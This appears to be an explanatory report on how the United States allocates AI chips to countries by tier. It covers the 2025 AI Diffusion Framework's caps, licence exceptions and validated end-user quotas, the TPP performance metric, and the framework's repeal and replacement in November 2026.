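# Tiered allocation of AI chips to countries: how the schemes work and what they can secure

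## What does it mean to allocate AI chips by tier, and why do it?

Under a tiered allocation of AI chips, a government sorts buyers into classes and gives each class different access to the processors that train and run advanced AI models. Governments usually sort buyers by country, though they can also sort by company or order size. Buyers in the top class can purchase more or less freely, those in the bottom class can get almost nothing, and those in between face a cap or need permission.

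The main case is the United States, home of the dominant chip designer, Nvidia. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls, published a worldwide scheme with three tiers of countries, the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. BIS never enforced it. The agency formally repealed it in November 2026 with a rule called *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, which also added a licence requirement for five more countries. (Anyone who looks up the 2026 text will find "SI", for Super Intelligence, in place of "AI", because an executive order changed the official term.)

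Sorting countries into tiers predates AI chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) still mentions special reporting requirements for computers sent to "Computer Tier 3".

### Why chips are a point of control

Building an AI system takes data, algorithms and computing power. Data, algorithms and the finished model are all information, so anyone who has a copy can make another for almost nothing. Computing power comes from chips, which are physical objects that somebody has to manufacture and ship.

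*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) bases its case for chip-based policy on four properties of computing power. Large-scale training is hard to hide because it often needs thousands of specialised chips in one data centre that uses a lot of electricity. Sellers can withhold chips. Officials can count chips and add up their computing power. A handful of firms dominate the key steps of production: design, fabrication, and the extreme ultraviolet lithography that prints the finest circuits.

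That concentration has persisted even where competitors have matched the leading chips' specifications. Del Sozzo and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, found that the best 2025 data-centre chip from AMD, Nvidia's main American competitor, was 1.12 times as fast as Nvidia's at 16-bit arithmetic. They judged this lead too small to threaten Nvidia's position, in large part because of Nvidia's software. A government with authority over a few such companies can regulate most of the world's supply.

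*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) compares AI chips to uranium, which states learned to track to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. The comparison is useful, but chips differ in an important way because their owners can rent them over a network to customers on other continents, which is impossible with enriched uranium.

Counting also gets harder once the chips have left the factory. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), US controls rest on the assumption that officials can check who is using a chip after its sale and for what, spot diversion through third countries, and stop barred buyers from renting equivalent computing power or pooling weaker chips. The controls themselves don't give officials any of these abilities. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, likewise say that the controls'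 effectiveness depends on reliable checks of where chips are, who has access to them and what they compute.

Chip controls have another limit, which Sastry and colleagues concede. Better algorithms reduce the number of chips needed for a given result, and some dangerous specialised models have never needed many. The controls therefore constrain the largest general-purpose systems most.

### Measuring a chip

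To write a rule about powerful chips, a regulator needs a definition of power. BIS uses total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate steps, in trillions per second. Each step multiplies two numbers and adds a third, which the industry counts as two operations, so the formula includes a factor of 2. The bit length is the number of binary digits in the numbers being multiplied. If a chip can work at several bit lengths, its highest score counts.

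Nvidia, for example, lists its H100 at 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second, but that figure assumes sparsity, a technique that lets a chip skip some of the zeros in its data. The University of Tübingen, which runs H100s in its own cluster, tells users to halve such figures for ordinary work. BIS counts ordinary, dense calculation, so the H100's speed is about 1,979 trillion operations per second, and multiplying 1,979 by 8 bits gives about 15,800 TPP. At 16 bits the chip runs half as fast but the bit length doubles, so the score is the same, whereas without the bit-length factor one chip would have several different scores.

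Total processing performance (TPP) gives regulators a common unit for measuring chip shipments. A shipment's TPP is the sum of its chips' TPPs, and dividing that sum by 15,800 converts it to H100-equivalents.

The main control threshold is 4,800 TPP, and the H100 has more than three times that. BIS's 2023 rule also covers chips with 1,600 TPP or more if their performance per square millimetre of silicon is high enough. Otherwise, a buyer could get the same computing power by combining smaller chips.

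Chipmakers can redesign their chips to avoid a threshold. In October 2022, BIS controlled only chips that both reached 4,800 TPP and exchanged data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia almost immediately responded with the A800 and H800, which Del Sozzo and colleagues describe as basically the restricted chips with slower connections (and, in the H800, weaker high-precision arithmetic). A year later, BIS dropped the connection-speed condition, which banned both chips.

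The best chip available in the United States in 2025 had 3.54 times the total processing performance (TPP) of the best chip that could be exported to China under the 2022 criteria, and 23.6 times that of the best chip exportable under the 2025 criteria. In December 2025 the US government approved exports of Nvidia's H200 to selected customers for a 25% fee, which brought the ratio back to 3.54. These ratios compare single chips, and they reflect the gap in what China can buy only if the controls work and nobody else sells it a comparable chip. TPP also doesn't measure memory size or bandwidth, which matter a great deal for AI.

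### How an export control works

Suppose a cloud company wants to install H100s in a data centre outside the United States. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes the chips, so they may never enter the United States, but they can still be subject to US law under the foreign direct product rule.

BIS's *Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules* set two conditions for advanced chips. First, the chip must be the direct product of specified US technology or software, or be made in a plant that is itself such a product or has a "major component" that is. A major component is equipment essential to production, including testing equipment. Second, someone in the transaction must have "knowledge" that the chip is bound for a listed place. In October 2022, the list was China and Macau. BIS lengthened it in 2023, and the 2025 framework replaced it with "worldwide".

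Most advanced chips depend at some stage on US software or tools, so the production condition excludes few of them. This gives the rules a broad reach, but the law firm Gibson Dunn says in *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access to Frontier AI* (2025) that the agency's use of these rules has arguably far outpaced its ability to enforce them abroad.

The cloud company's order falls under US law, but whether it needs an export licence depends on the item, the destination, the buyer and the intended use. An export licence is government permission for a particular export, re-export or transfer within a country. For AI chips, the buyer's nationality matters as much as the destination. Under the headquarters test, BIS classifies a company by where it or its ultimate parent is based, wherever the chips go, so a Chinese firm's subsidiary in Malaysia counts as Chinese.

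The rules consider who owns a buyer because Chinese companies could otherwise buy controlled chips through subsidiaries in countries that needed no licence. BIS cited credible reports of this in 2025. The ownership test can also help a buyer. The November 2026 rule exempts chips bound for American-headquartered companies from the new licence requirement for the five added countries, provided the companies report. The test depends on the seller knowing who owns the buyer, and the same rule requires exporters, foundries and data centres to investigate direct and indirect ownership.

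A licence exception is a standing permission to export without an individual licence that would otherwise be required, as long as the shipment meets set conditions. One exception, which BIS created in 2023, covers powerful chips not designed or marketed for data centres, among other things. The exporter notifies BIS, which has 25 calendar days to review the notice, and can ship the chips if BIS raises no objection.

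If no exception fits, the company applies for a licence, and officials start from a published default. Under a presumption of approval, they grant the licence unless they find a reason to refuse. Under a presumption of denial, they refuse it unless the applicant persuades them otherwise. Officials review some applications case by case, with no presumption either way. Much of the difference between tiers lies in these defaults, because exports to two countries may both require a licence, yet one country gets its chips after some paperwork and the other gets none.

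### The controls before 2025

The October 2022 controls mainly targeted China. They required licences for advanced chips and for certain equipment used to make them. Gibson Dunn describes a "chokepoint" strategy, in which BIS focused on four areas where the United States and its allies held a clear technical lead: chips, chipmaking machines, the components of those machines, and design software.

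In October 2023 BIS extended the chip controls to three of its country groups: D:1 (countries of national security concern), D:4 (missile technology concerns) and D:5 (US arms embargoes), leaving out close partners that also appear in its more favourable groups. BIS applied a presumption of denial to applications for the arms-embargoed countries and Macau. It applied a presumption of approval to applications for the other listed countries, unless the buyer had its headquarters or ultimate parent in an arms-embargoed country or Macau. Buyers everywhere else needed no licence, subject to the same headquarters test. The controls therefore already had three levels of treatment, though nobody called them tiers.

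In October 2024 BIS opened a faster route for data centre operators in countries that needed licences, except those under an arms embargo. An operator could apply to become a validated end user and, once vetted, receive chips without a licence for each shipment, subject to security conditions. In December 2024 BIS added controls on high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI processor.

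Before the 2025 framework, as BIS explained, the controls rested on a finding that military and intelligence services in certain countries could make use of even small numbers of advanced chips, so the right quantity for those buyers was zero or near it. The framework addressed a different concern, that other buyers might acquire enough chips to train the most advanced models. On this view, a university's few hundred chips are harmless, but a cluster of a hundred thousand may not be. This is why the framework has caps and a middle tier, neither of which an embargo on China alone would require.

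### What the tiers are for

Officials and analysts have given at least five reasons for rationing chips, and a scheme can succeed at one while failing at another.

The oldest reason is to keep computing power from rivals. BIS justified the 2022 and 2023 controls by citing China's military modernisation, weapons development and surveillance, and it gives much the same grounds in 2026 for restricting Chinese companies' use of chips in foreign data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that all nations also share an interest in denying chips to terrorist groups and small pariah states. Achieving this aim depends on who uses the chips, so a scheme that tracks every chip to a lawful address still fails if the operator there rents computing power to a customer the scheme is meant to exclude.

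A separate aim is to keep the largest training runs at home or with allies. In its fact sheet on the January 2025 framework, the White House spoke of "keeping frontier training at home". BIS said more broadly that the clusters needed for the most advanced models should be in places with a comparatively low risk of diversion or misuse. This aim mainly concerns where companies build models, and the framework put no new restriction on foreigners using even the best American models through apps and programming interfaces.

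A third concern is protecting model weights, the numbers that training produces. Whoever holds them can run the model without repeating the training. BIS warned that a thief could copy them and send them anywhere in the world instantly, so the framework put security conditions on where companies store them. Hendrycks and colleagues rightly treat this as a separate task from tracking chips, because weights could be stolen in a well-guarded country even if every chip were accounted for.

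The United States also uses access to chips to bargain with other governments. The White House offered to double the caps of governments that aligned their export controls, clean energy and technology security efforts with Washington's. Gibson Dunn read the framework as an attempt to use the American and allied lead in chips as leverage over where and how others develop AI. The November 2026 rule relies more on threats. BIS will watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and is prepared to consider import restrictions or a downgrade in their export-control status. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, place AI in a wider literature on states that sit at the hub of an economic network and can cut others off. Such coercion, they warn, "invites exit", and the leverage lasts only while the other countries cannot buy chips elsewhere.

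The final aim is to spread American technology so that, in the White House's words, "the world's AI runs on American rails". BIS also argued that the benefits of AI will not reach much of the world unless trusted foreign organisations can get chips in large numbers. Spreading American technology conflicts with the other aims, because every cap on a middle-tier country also limits American sales there. The 2025 framework tried to reconcile them by letting buyers qualify for more chips through better security, so the result depended heavily on where it set the caps and how hard it was to qualify for more.

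## How did the AI Diffusion Framework divide up access to chips?

The AI Diffusion Framework, which the Bureau of Industry and Security published on 15 January 2025, required exporters to get a licence to send controlled AI chips to any country, but its exceptions, quotas and presumptions treated a sale to a Norwegian university very differently from a sale to a Chinese cloud company. The rule does not number its groups of countries, but Gibson Dunn and other commentators call them Tier 1 (close allies), Tier 2 (most of the world) and Tier 3 (arms-embargoed countries and Macau).

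BIS said it required a licence even for sales it meant to approve so that it could see where the chips were going, who would use them and for what, and attach conditions to the sales.

### Allies and embargoed countries

Eighteen places shared the top tier with the United States. Twelve were in Europe: the United Kingdom, Ireland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Belgium, the Netherlands, Sweden, Norway, Denmark and Finland. The other six were Canada, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia and New Zealand. BIS described the changes for them as minimal. An exception called Artificial Intelligence Authorization let companies there buy unlimited chips without a licence.

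To use the exception, the buyer had to sign a one-time certificate promising to keep the chips away from prohibited users and uses, not to pass them to companies outside the top tier, and not to rent outsiders enough computing power to train the most advanced models. The seller had to send BIS the certificate only if BIS asked for it or the buyer's purchases reached 253 million TPP, or about 16,000 H100s. A German manufacturer buying 2,000 H100s would have been well below that threshold.

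A data centre qualified only if both it and its parent company were in top-tier countries. Poland was outside the top tier, so a Polish company's data centre in Germany didn't qualify, and neither did a German company's data centre in Poland.

BIS left the existing restrictions on arms-embargoed countries and Macau in place. Gibson Dunn listed 23 countries in this group, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, but also Cyprus, Haiti and Zimbabwe. BIS presumed denial for any licence application from these countries or from their companies' subsidiaries abroad, gave them no quota, and barred data centres there from validated end user status. They kept one exception, created in 2023, for powerful chips not designed or marketed for data centres. Exporters who used it now had to state the chip's memory bandwidth, whether the buyer would combine the chips into a cluster, and how big that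 cluster would be.

### Routes for the middle tier

All other countries fell into the middle tier. The Center for Strategic and International Studies analysis *The AI Diffusion Framework* pointed out that this put India, Israel, Singapore and Switzerland in the same group as Yemen.

The rule tightened access for some of these countries and loosened it for others. Buyers in Switzerland and Malaysia had not needed a licence before. Buyers in parts of the Middle East and Central Asia had needed one for any controlled chip since 2023, and CSIS noted that the rule gave them ways to get chips without one. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) described the rule as streamlining licences for both large and small orders. That description fit the second group of buyers better than it fit the Swiss.

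BIS kept two kinds of shipment out of the quotas. Chips not designed or marketed for data centres could go anywhere outside the embargoed group. Private companies could also receive controlled chips to develop them, build them into products or store them, as long as they tracked what entered and left each facility and didn't use the chips to train models. This second exception, called Advanced Compute Manufacturing, protected supply chains. Without it, a server factory in Malaysia could have used up the country's quota on machines bound for Texas.

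An exception for small orders let a company in a middle-tier country import up to 26.9 million TPP of chips (about 1,700 H100s) per calendar year without a licence. These chips didn't count against the national cap, and the rule didn't limit how many companies in a country could use the exception.

BIS tried to stop companies from splitting their orders. It defined the buyer as the ultimate parent, so a conglomerate couldn't claim a separate allowance for each subsidiary, and it excluded sales through distributors. The buyer had to certify that it was within its limit. The seller had to send BIS that certificate within 30 days and give advance notice of any shipment of 3.2 million TPP, or about 200 H100s. These safeguards depended heavily on buyers telling the truth about who owned them. A hundred shell companies would have looked much the same on paper as a hundred separate companies, which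 together could have imported 170,000 H100s in a single year, more than three times the three-year national cap.

**The national cap.** Larger orders needed a licence. BIS would presume approval until the licences it had granted for a country from 2025 to 2027 added up to 790 million TPP, about 50,000 H100s. After that it would refuse. CSIS put the cost of that many H100s at roughly $1.25 billion.

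The cap covered only chips licensed from 2025 onwards, and chips that broke, went missing or left the country stopped counting towards it. Applicants had to attach a purchase order, which made it harder to reserve capacity without a firm plan to buy. Licences would generally last one year instead of the usual four. BIS promised to publish a running total for each country. It didn't divide a country's cap among buyers, so early applicants had the advantage.

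A government could up to double its cap, to about 100,000 H100s, by assuring the US government that it would protect the chips. The published rule included a heading for countries that had given these assurances but listed none.

The licensing text was unclear about companies from the top tier that operated in capped countries. An American company's data centre in Malaysia, for example, fell under both a clause that presumed approval for top-tier companies, with no limit on quantity, and one that applied the cap to shipments into Malaysia. BIS's later guidance, *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), suggests that the cap applied, since any amount approved under a licence would count against the host country's cap.

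A data centre owner that wanted tens of thousands of chips, and didn't want to compete for a share of the national cap, could apply to become a **national validated end user**. Approval covered one company in one country and gave it its own quota. The quota limited the total number of chips the company could have installed there, not the number it could add each year. It started at about 40,000 H100-equivalents in the first quarter of 2025 and rose by 20,000 a quarter to about 120,000 in the first quarter of 2026. It then rose by about 50,000 a quarter to about 270,000 at the end of 2026, and was about 320,000 throughout 2027.

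BIS used an imaginary company, ABC, to explain how validation affects the national cap. Until BIS validates ABC, every chip it gets under a licence counts against the host country's cap. After that, ABC needs no licences and has its own allocation, which doesn't count against the country's cap.

The owner had to meet the security standard that the US government sets for cloud services holding its most sensitive unclassified data, and have an outside assessor certify this every year. It had to vet staff, guard or electronically monitor the perimeter around the clock, and have no ties to the military or intelligence services of embargoed countries. It had to show that it no longer depended on advanced chips or networking equipment from Chinese companies. CSIS expected this to be complex and costly, because many middle-tier countries had built their networks with cheap Chinese hardware. The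 owner had to report its inventory and customers twice a year. Applicants also had to explain how they could show that the chips were still in the country, and BIS suggested measuring how long signals took to reach nearby secure servers.

The rule was unclear about whether a company could qualify without its government's help. One part said that officials "may" seek assurances from the government before granting the status, but guidelines in an annex made companies eligible only if a government-to-government arrangement existed. On the stricter reading, a well-run operator in a country without one would have stayed under the national cap.

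Because these routes were separate, the national cap mainly restricted buyers that BIS hadn't vetted, and a country could have far more chips than its cap. Suppose a middle-tier country had doubled its cap to 100,000 H100-equivalents, had two national validated end users with 540,000 between them, and hosted three large American cloud companies with 70,000 each. By the end of 2026 it could have had 850,000 H100-equivalents, 17 times the headline figure of 50,000, before counting any small orders.

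### Cloud companies from the top tier

The licence exception for allied companies applied only inside the top tier, so these companies needed another way to build data centres elsewhere. BIS offered them universal validated end user status, a single authorisation for data centres anywhere outside the arms-embargoed countries and Macau. Companies with this status had to give BIS 180 days' notice before shipping chips to a new data centre and 60 days' before moving chips between countries.

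The company also had to limit where it put its computing power. BIS set the limits as shares of all the AI computing power, measured in TPP, that the company, its parents and its subsidiaries owned. At most 25% could be outside the top tier, and at most 7% in any one middle-tier country. A US company also had to keep at least half in the United States. According to Gibson Dunn, US export regulations had never before contained a requirement of this kind.

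A US cloud company that owns one million H100-equivalents must keep at least 500,000 in the United States. It can put up to 250,000 in the middle tier, with no more than 70,000 in any one country. If it places the maximum in each of Malaysia, India and the United Arab Emirates, it has used 210,000, and the remaining 40,000 have to go to a fourth middle-tier country, such as Brazil. If it keeps only the minimum at home, the other 250,000 go to allies such as Japan or Germany.

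Now suppose its Malaysian customers want 100,000 H100-equivalents. For that to be 7% of the total, the company must own about 1.43 million, at least 714,000 of them in the United States. To add 30,000 in Malaysia, it has to add about 400,000 elsewhere.

Since the limits were percentages, they rose with the company's total number of chips. A cloud company with 200,000 H100-equivalents could have put only 14,000 in Malaysia. It might have done better to apply for national status there, which allowed 100,000 by the end of 2025. BIS opened that status to companies from anywhere outside the embargoed group.

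The percentages were close to existing practice for the industry as a whole. CSIS, using data from the research firm SemiAnalysis, found that more than half of AI data centre capacity was already in the United States and more than three quarters was in the top tier. The limits would therefore have mainly constrained companies that planned to put a larger share of their capacity outside the United States or the top tier.

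BIS also controlled the models trained on large clusters. The rule required a licence to export the weights of any closed model (one whose weights are unpublished) trained with 10²⁶ or more operations. BIS would presume that licences should be denied for companies based outside the top tier. Companies from the top tier needed no licence, and could store weights in a middle-tier country if the facility met the main security conditions for validated end users. The control also covered models that foreign companies trained abroad on chips subject to US rules, and Gibson Dunn expected few closed models of that size to fall outside it. BIS exempted published weights because it judged that the benefits of open models outweighed their risks for the time being. It also exempted closed models less capable than the best open one, since there would be little reason to steal a model when a better one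 was free to download.

### How much computing power the caps allowed

BIS set the caps in TPP, so each cap allowed fewer chips if the chips were more powerful. Nvidia's H100 has a TPP of 15,800, while its newer B200 and GB300 have about 36,000 and 60,000, according to SemiAnalysis figures used by CSIS. CSIS calculated that a cap of about 50,000 H100s would allow about 22,000 B200s or 13,200 GB300s. The rest of the table is calculated the same way.

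| Limit | Million TPP | H100s | B200s | GB300s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small orders, per company per year | 26.9 | 1,700 | 750 | 450 |
| National cap, 2025–2027 | 790 | 50,000 | 22,000 | 13,200 |
| National validated end user, end of 2025 | 1,582.5 | 100,000 | 44,000 | 26,400 |
| National validated end user, end of 2026 | 4,272.75 | 270,000 | 119,000 | 71,200 |
| National validated end user, end of 2027 | 5,064 | 320,000 | 141,000 | 84,400 |

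Assuming that chip performance doubles every 1.9 years, CSIS estimated that by 2027 the national cap would allow only about 6,400 of the best chips then on sale. It warned that hardware could improve faster or slower than this, and concluded that caps that seem generous become more restrictive over time.

A country with 13,200 GB300s has as much computing power as one with 50,000 H100s, and fewer machines to house and connect. But its computing power shrinks relative to that of the leading companies, which are buying the new chips without a cap. This matters if the country wants to compete with the leading developers, but not if it only wants to run a hospital's AI system, which needs a certain amount of computing power whatever anyone else has.

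One year's small-order allowance, 1,700 H100s, would have been enough for a slow training run on the scale of the best models of 2023, though well below what the most advanced models needed, as BIS had said. At 16 bits, an H100 has a peak speed of about 989 trillion operations per second. If a training run achieved 40% of that, 1,700 H100s would take about six months to perform 10²⁵ operations, the level CSIS gives for GPT-4. They would take nearly five years to perform 10²⁶, the threshold in the model weights control.

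The national cap was much less of an obstacle. A single developer using all 50,000 H100s could perform 10²⁶ operations in about two months. A national validated end user with its full 2027 quota could do it in nine days. The chip quotas alone therefore couldn't stop developers from training models above the threshold in the middle tier. As a separate condition, BIS barred validated companies from training such models outside the top tier without permission. Most other buyers would have had only part of the national cap.

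The quotas could limit the size of an operator's clusters relative to those of the leading companies. BIS said it had set the quotas for national validated end users about 12 months, "or one generation", behind the clusters it expected the most advanced models to need. An operator in India or Brazil would always be able to build what the leading American companies had built a year earlier. BIS hoped this delay would give people time to understand each generation of models and develop safeguards before the largest clusters spread around the world.

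Delaying the growth of clusters doesn't necessarily delay models equally, because an operator with half the chips can train for twice as long, and better algorithms reduce the number of operations needed. The quotas also applied to whoever owned the chips, so a developer could have rented from two national operators at once, with the condition on training as the only obstacle.

The delay also depended on BIS's forecast being right. If each quota was a year behind the largest clusters, BIS expected those clusters to have roughly 320,000 H100-equivalents in 2026, the amount it allowed in 2027. Soon after the rule came out, CSIS cited a SemiAnalysis projection that campuses drawing about a gigawatt would open in the United States within two years. At 2.5 kilowatts per GB300, including its share of networking and cooling, a gigawatt can run 400,000 GB300s, or about 1.5 million H100-equivalents.

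A cluster that filled one such campus in 2026 would have nearly five times the computing power that BIS's schedule implied, more than five times the quota of a national validated end user at the end of that year, and thirty times the cap for a middle-tier country. If the largest clusters of 2026 are close to this size, the framework would have kept national operators further behind than the one generation BIS intended.

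The national cap would have fallen behind even faster, since it was fixed for three years. BIS observed that leading developers were increasing their computing power severalfold each year. If the largest cluster triples in size every year, a fixed cap that starts at half its size will be a sixth of its size after one year and an eighteenth after two.

An indexed cap would address this by tying the limit to a measure that changes over time, though its effect depends heavily on the measure chosen. If BIS had indexed the national cap to chip performance, using the doubling time that CSIS assumed, the cap would have roughly tripled in three years, and a country could always have bought about the same number of up-to-date chips. But it would still have fallen behind companies that were buying more chips each year as well as better ones. Indexing the cap to the previous year's largest cluster would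 have kept the gap at one year however fast the leaders grew, and the cap would have tightened automatically if they slowed down.

Indexing the limit to the largest cluster would require somebody to measure that cluster, and companies have reasons to keep its size secret or to exaggerate it. Buyers would also find it harder to plan a data centre that takes years to build, since next year's limit would depend on what a few American companies did. BIS published a three-year schedule to give industry predictability. But it planned to review the allocations for later years annually with the Departments of State, Energy and Defense, and those reviews could have served as a rough index from 2028.

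Some of the framework's limits adjusted over time. Universal validated end users were limited to a share of their total chips, so the number allowed rose whenever they bought more, wherever they put them. The control on model weights loosened whenever someone published a better open model. Only the middle tier's own buyers had limits that depended entirely on a forecast from January 2025.

### Withdrawal and repeal

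The rule took effect on 13 January 2025, a week before the change of administration. Companies could use some parts immediately, such as the new licence exceptions, and had until 15 May to comply with most of the rule. The strictest security conditions for data centres would have applied from January 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) received 67 public comments on the rule.

On 13 May 2025, BIS announced that it intended to rescind the framework. Reed Smith's *BIS plans to rescind Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) says that Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of the agency, told staff not to enforce it in the meantime. According to Kharon, which covers sanctions and export controls, the announcement came 48 hours before companies had to comply, and BIS cited the rule's "burdensome" regulatory requirements. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting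 GPU Remote Access* (2026) adds that industry and American allies had protested about the rule's effects. *BIS Reverses Course on AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), by the law firm Cassidy Levy Kent, describes a shift from broad licensing towards narrower, risk-based controls.

None of these reasons shows that the tiers had failed. BIS never applied the caps, so only the framework's design can be assessed. Nobody knows how many companies would have qualified for validated status, how quickly countries would have used up their allocations, or whether buyers would have used the small-order exception to evade the caps.

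Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) reported that BIS had promised a formal notice of repeal and a replacement rule. Neither came quickly. The May announcement didn't change the regulations, although some commentators wrote as if it had. The eCFR page *License Exception Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA)*, part of the government's online code of regulations, still carried the exception for top-tier buyers in August 2026. For eighteen months the framework stayed in the regulations with an instruction not to enforce it. Some of its provisions repeated or reinforced older guidance, and Morrison Foerster noted that companies couldn't tell whether those provisions still applied.

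The formal repeal came with the rule on remote access that took effect on 19 November 2026. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the agency's press release, attributes the drafting to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. The rule removed most of the framework, including several licence exceptions and the control on model weights. It also ended the worldwide licence requirement, restoring the 2023 list of countries in its place, so the national caps had nothing to apply to. A buyer in Poland or Switzerland can again import any number of chips without a licence, subject to the usual checks on ownership and use. But BIS added a licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, all in the framework's middle tier.

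Morrison Foerster identified two parts of the framework that BIS kept. One is the Advanced Compute Manufacturing exception, which is useful again because a server factory in Malaysia now needs a licence for chips. The other is the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips, which lets BIS regulate what happens to a chip made in Taiwan even after it has gone to a country that needs no licence. BIS does this in the November 2026 rule, which requires a licence for chips anywhere in the world if the seller knows they will go into a data centre providing significant computing power to companies from China or another arms-embargoed country.

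## How is a country placed in a tier?

US officials place each country in a tier using three stated criteria. The country's export controls should match American ones, so that its own officials stop the shipments US officials would stop. There should be a low risk of diversion, which is the movement of a lawfully exported chip to a place, owner or use that the rules forbid. The country should also be strategically aligned with the United States. Poland and Malaysia were both in the middle tier in January 2025, but today a Malaysian buyer needs a licence for AI chips and a Polish buyer does not.

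None of these criteria is a measurement, and a country can do well on one and badly on another. Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Establishes Export Control Framework* (2025), a law firm's account of the January 2025 rule, describes exceptions for transactions that BIS thought had a low risk of diversion, or that would otherwise advance US security or foreign policy, including technological leadership. On that wording, a sale could qualify on either ground.

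### Testing the 2025 lists

Carnegie Endowment's *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI’s Global Spread* (2025) grouped the eighteen top-tier allies into members of the Five Eyes intelligence partnership, countries with key roles in the AI supply chain (such as Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan), and close NATO allies. A role in the supply chain gives a country leverage, although it isn't one of the three stated criteria. Taiwan makes the chips and the Netherlands makes the lithography machines, so the United States needs both governments to cooperate for its controls on China to work.

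Strategic alignment explains the list poorly. Nineteen of NATO's 32 members were in the middle tier. They included Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, which CSIS described as vigorous supporters of US security initiatives, especially since Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Portugal and Greece were also in the middle tier, while Ireland, which is neutral and outside NATO, was in the top one. CSIS suggested that Switzerland might have been left out of the top tier because of its neutrality, but that would make Ireland's inclusion hard to explain.

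On paper, export controls don't separate these countries either. All EU members apply the same regulation on exports of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. BIS had also long trusted many of the excluded countries with other sensitive items. Its Country Group A:5, the most favoured group for strategic trade, included Poland, the Baltic states, Portugal, Switzerland and India.

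Enforcement does vary within the EU, because national authorities issue the licences and police compliance. CSIS inferred that Washington had applied an unofficial second filter, which otherwise dependable allies could fail because they lacked institutional capacity or rigour, or because officials saw them as diversion risks. It thought officials had flagged partners in Eastern Europe and Southeast Asia as diversion risks. This is the most plausible explanation of the list, but it is still an inference. The Portuguese government could not have learned from the list whether its problem was too few inspectors, too many suspicious re-exports, or too little influence in Washington.

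The middle tier is even harder to explain by a single standard. CSIS gave different reasons for different members. It cited India's legacy of nonalignment, and described Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates as major AI investors outside Western intelligence-sharing arrangements. Placing these countries in the same tier as Yemen reflects badly on the scheme but had little practical effect, since Yemen was never going to reach its cap. The shared cap was a problem for countries likely to reach it. A country with a strong legal system and several large data centres under construction started with the same cap as one with neither, and its government could at most double it.

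### A line through a single market

The framework put ten EU members in the top tier and sixteen in the middle tier. It put the remaining member, Cyprus, in the bottom tier because Cyprus appears on the US list of arms-embargoed countries.

The European Commission objected on the day the White House announced the framework. In a joint statement, Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič, the commissioners for technology and trade, expressed concern about restrictions on some member states and their companies. They argued that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk, and that selling it chips without limits was in America's interest. CSIS expected Poland and the Baltic states to feel slighted, "and bitterly so".

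The EU's lack of an internal customs border also supported the Commission's position. If a Dutch company had lawfully imported 1,000 H100s through Rotterdam and then sold them to a buyer in Warsaw, the framework would have required a separate authorisation from BIS for that sale. But a lorry can normally drive from Rotterdam to Warsaw without a customs declaration, and EU law generally forbids member states from restricting exports to one another. No Dutch, German or Polish official would have had a duty to notice the shipment, and one who tried to stop it might have been breaking EU law. The restriction would have depended on the Dutch company keeping the promise in its certificate, and on American investigators finding out if it didn't.

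Having no border between member states also undermines the idea that Germany is a lower-risk destination than Bulgaria. A smuggler can buy chips in Germany, move them freely to whichever member state has the weakest checks, and export them from the EU there. If BIS was worried about chips leaving through Eastern Europe, unlimited sales to Germany left that route open, and if it wasn't, diversion was a poor reason to cap Poland.

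The line makes more sense as a rule about where companies build large data centres. Nobody can move a cluster of 50,000 chips across a border unnoticed, and a new campus near Warsaw would be easy to spot. BIS could therefore have kept the largest clusters in its chosen countries even inside a single market. But it would then have had to explain why Spain was a better place for a cluster than Poland, and low diversion risk, the easiest criterion to defend in public, would have done little to justify that choice.

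### The five countries added in 2026

The November 2026 rule drops the line through Europe. It restores the 2023 licence requirement for country groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, and adds Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Leaving aside the embargoed countries, and buyers with parent companies there, the changes look like this:

| Buyer's country | 2023 rule | 2025 framework (never enforced) | Since 19 November 2026 |
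|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, Japan | No licence | Top tier | No licence |
| Poland, Switzerland, India | No licence | Middle tier | No licence |
| Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil | No licence | Middle tier | Licence, unless the buyer is US-headquartered |
| UAE, Saudi Arabia | Licence | Middle tier | Licence |

Morrison Foerster notes that whoever exports, re-exports or transfers chips under the exemption for American buyers must report it. If Microsoft buys chips for a new data centre in Johor, in southern Malaysia, the seller reports the shipment and needs no licence. The seller would have to apply for one if the buyer were Malaysian, German or Japanese. The 2025 framework would have let German and Japanese cloud companies seek the same worldwide authorisation as American ones, so in these five countries the newer rule is less generous to allies.

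US authorities can fine or prosecute a parent company headquartered in America, which gives it a strong reason to watch its own staff, though this doesn't physically stop a warehouse worker in Johor from stealing a server. The exemption therefore makes sense if the main danger is a dishonest owner, and much less sense if the danger comes from where the chips are kept. It applies only to the five added countries, so an American company still needs a licence to send chips to its own data centre in the UAE, even though the argument about ownership applies equally there.

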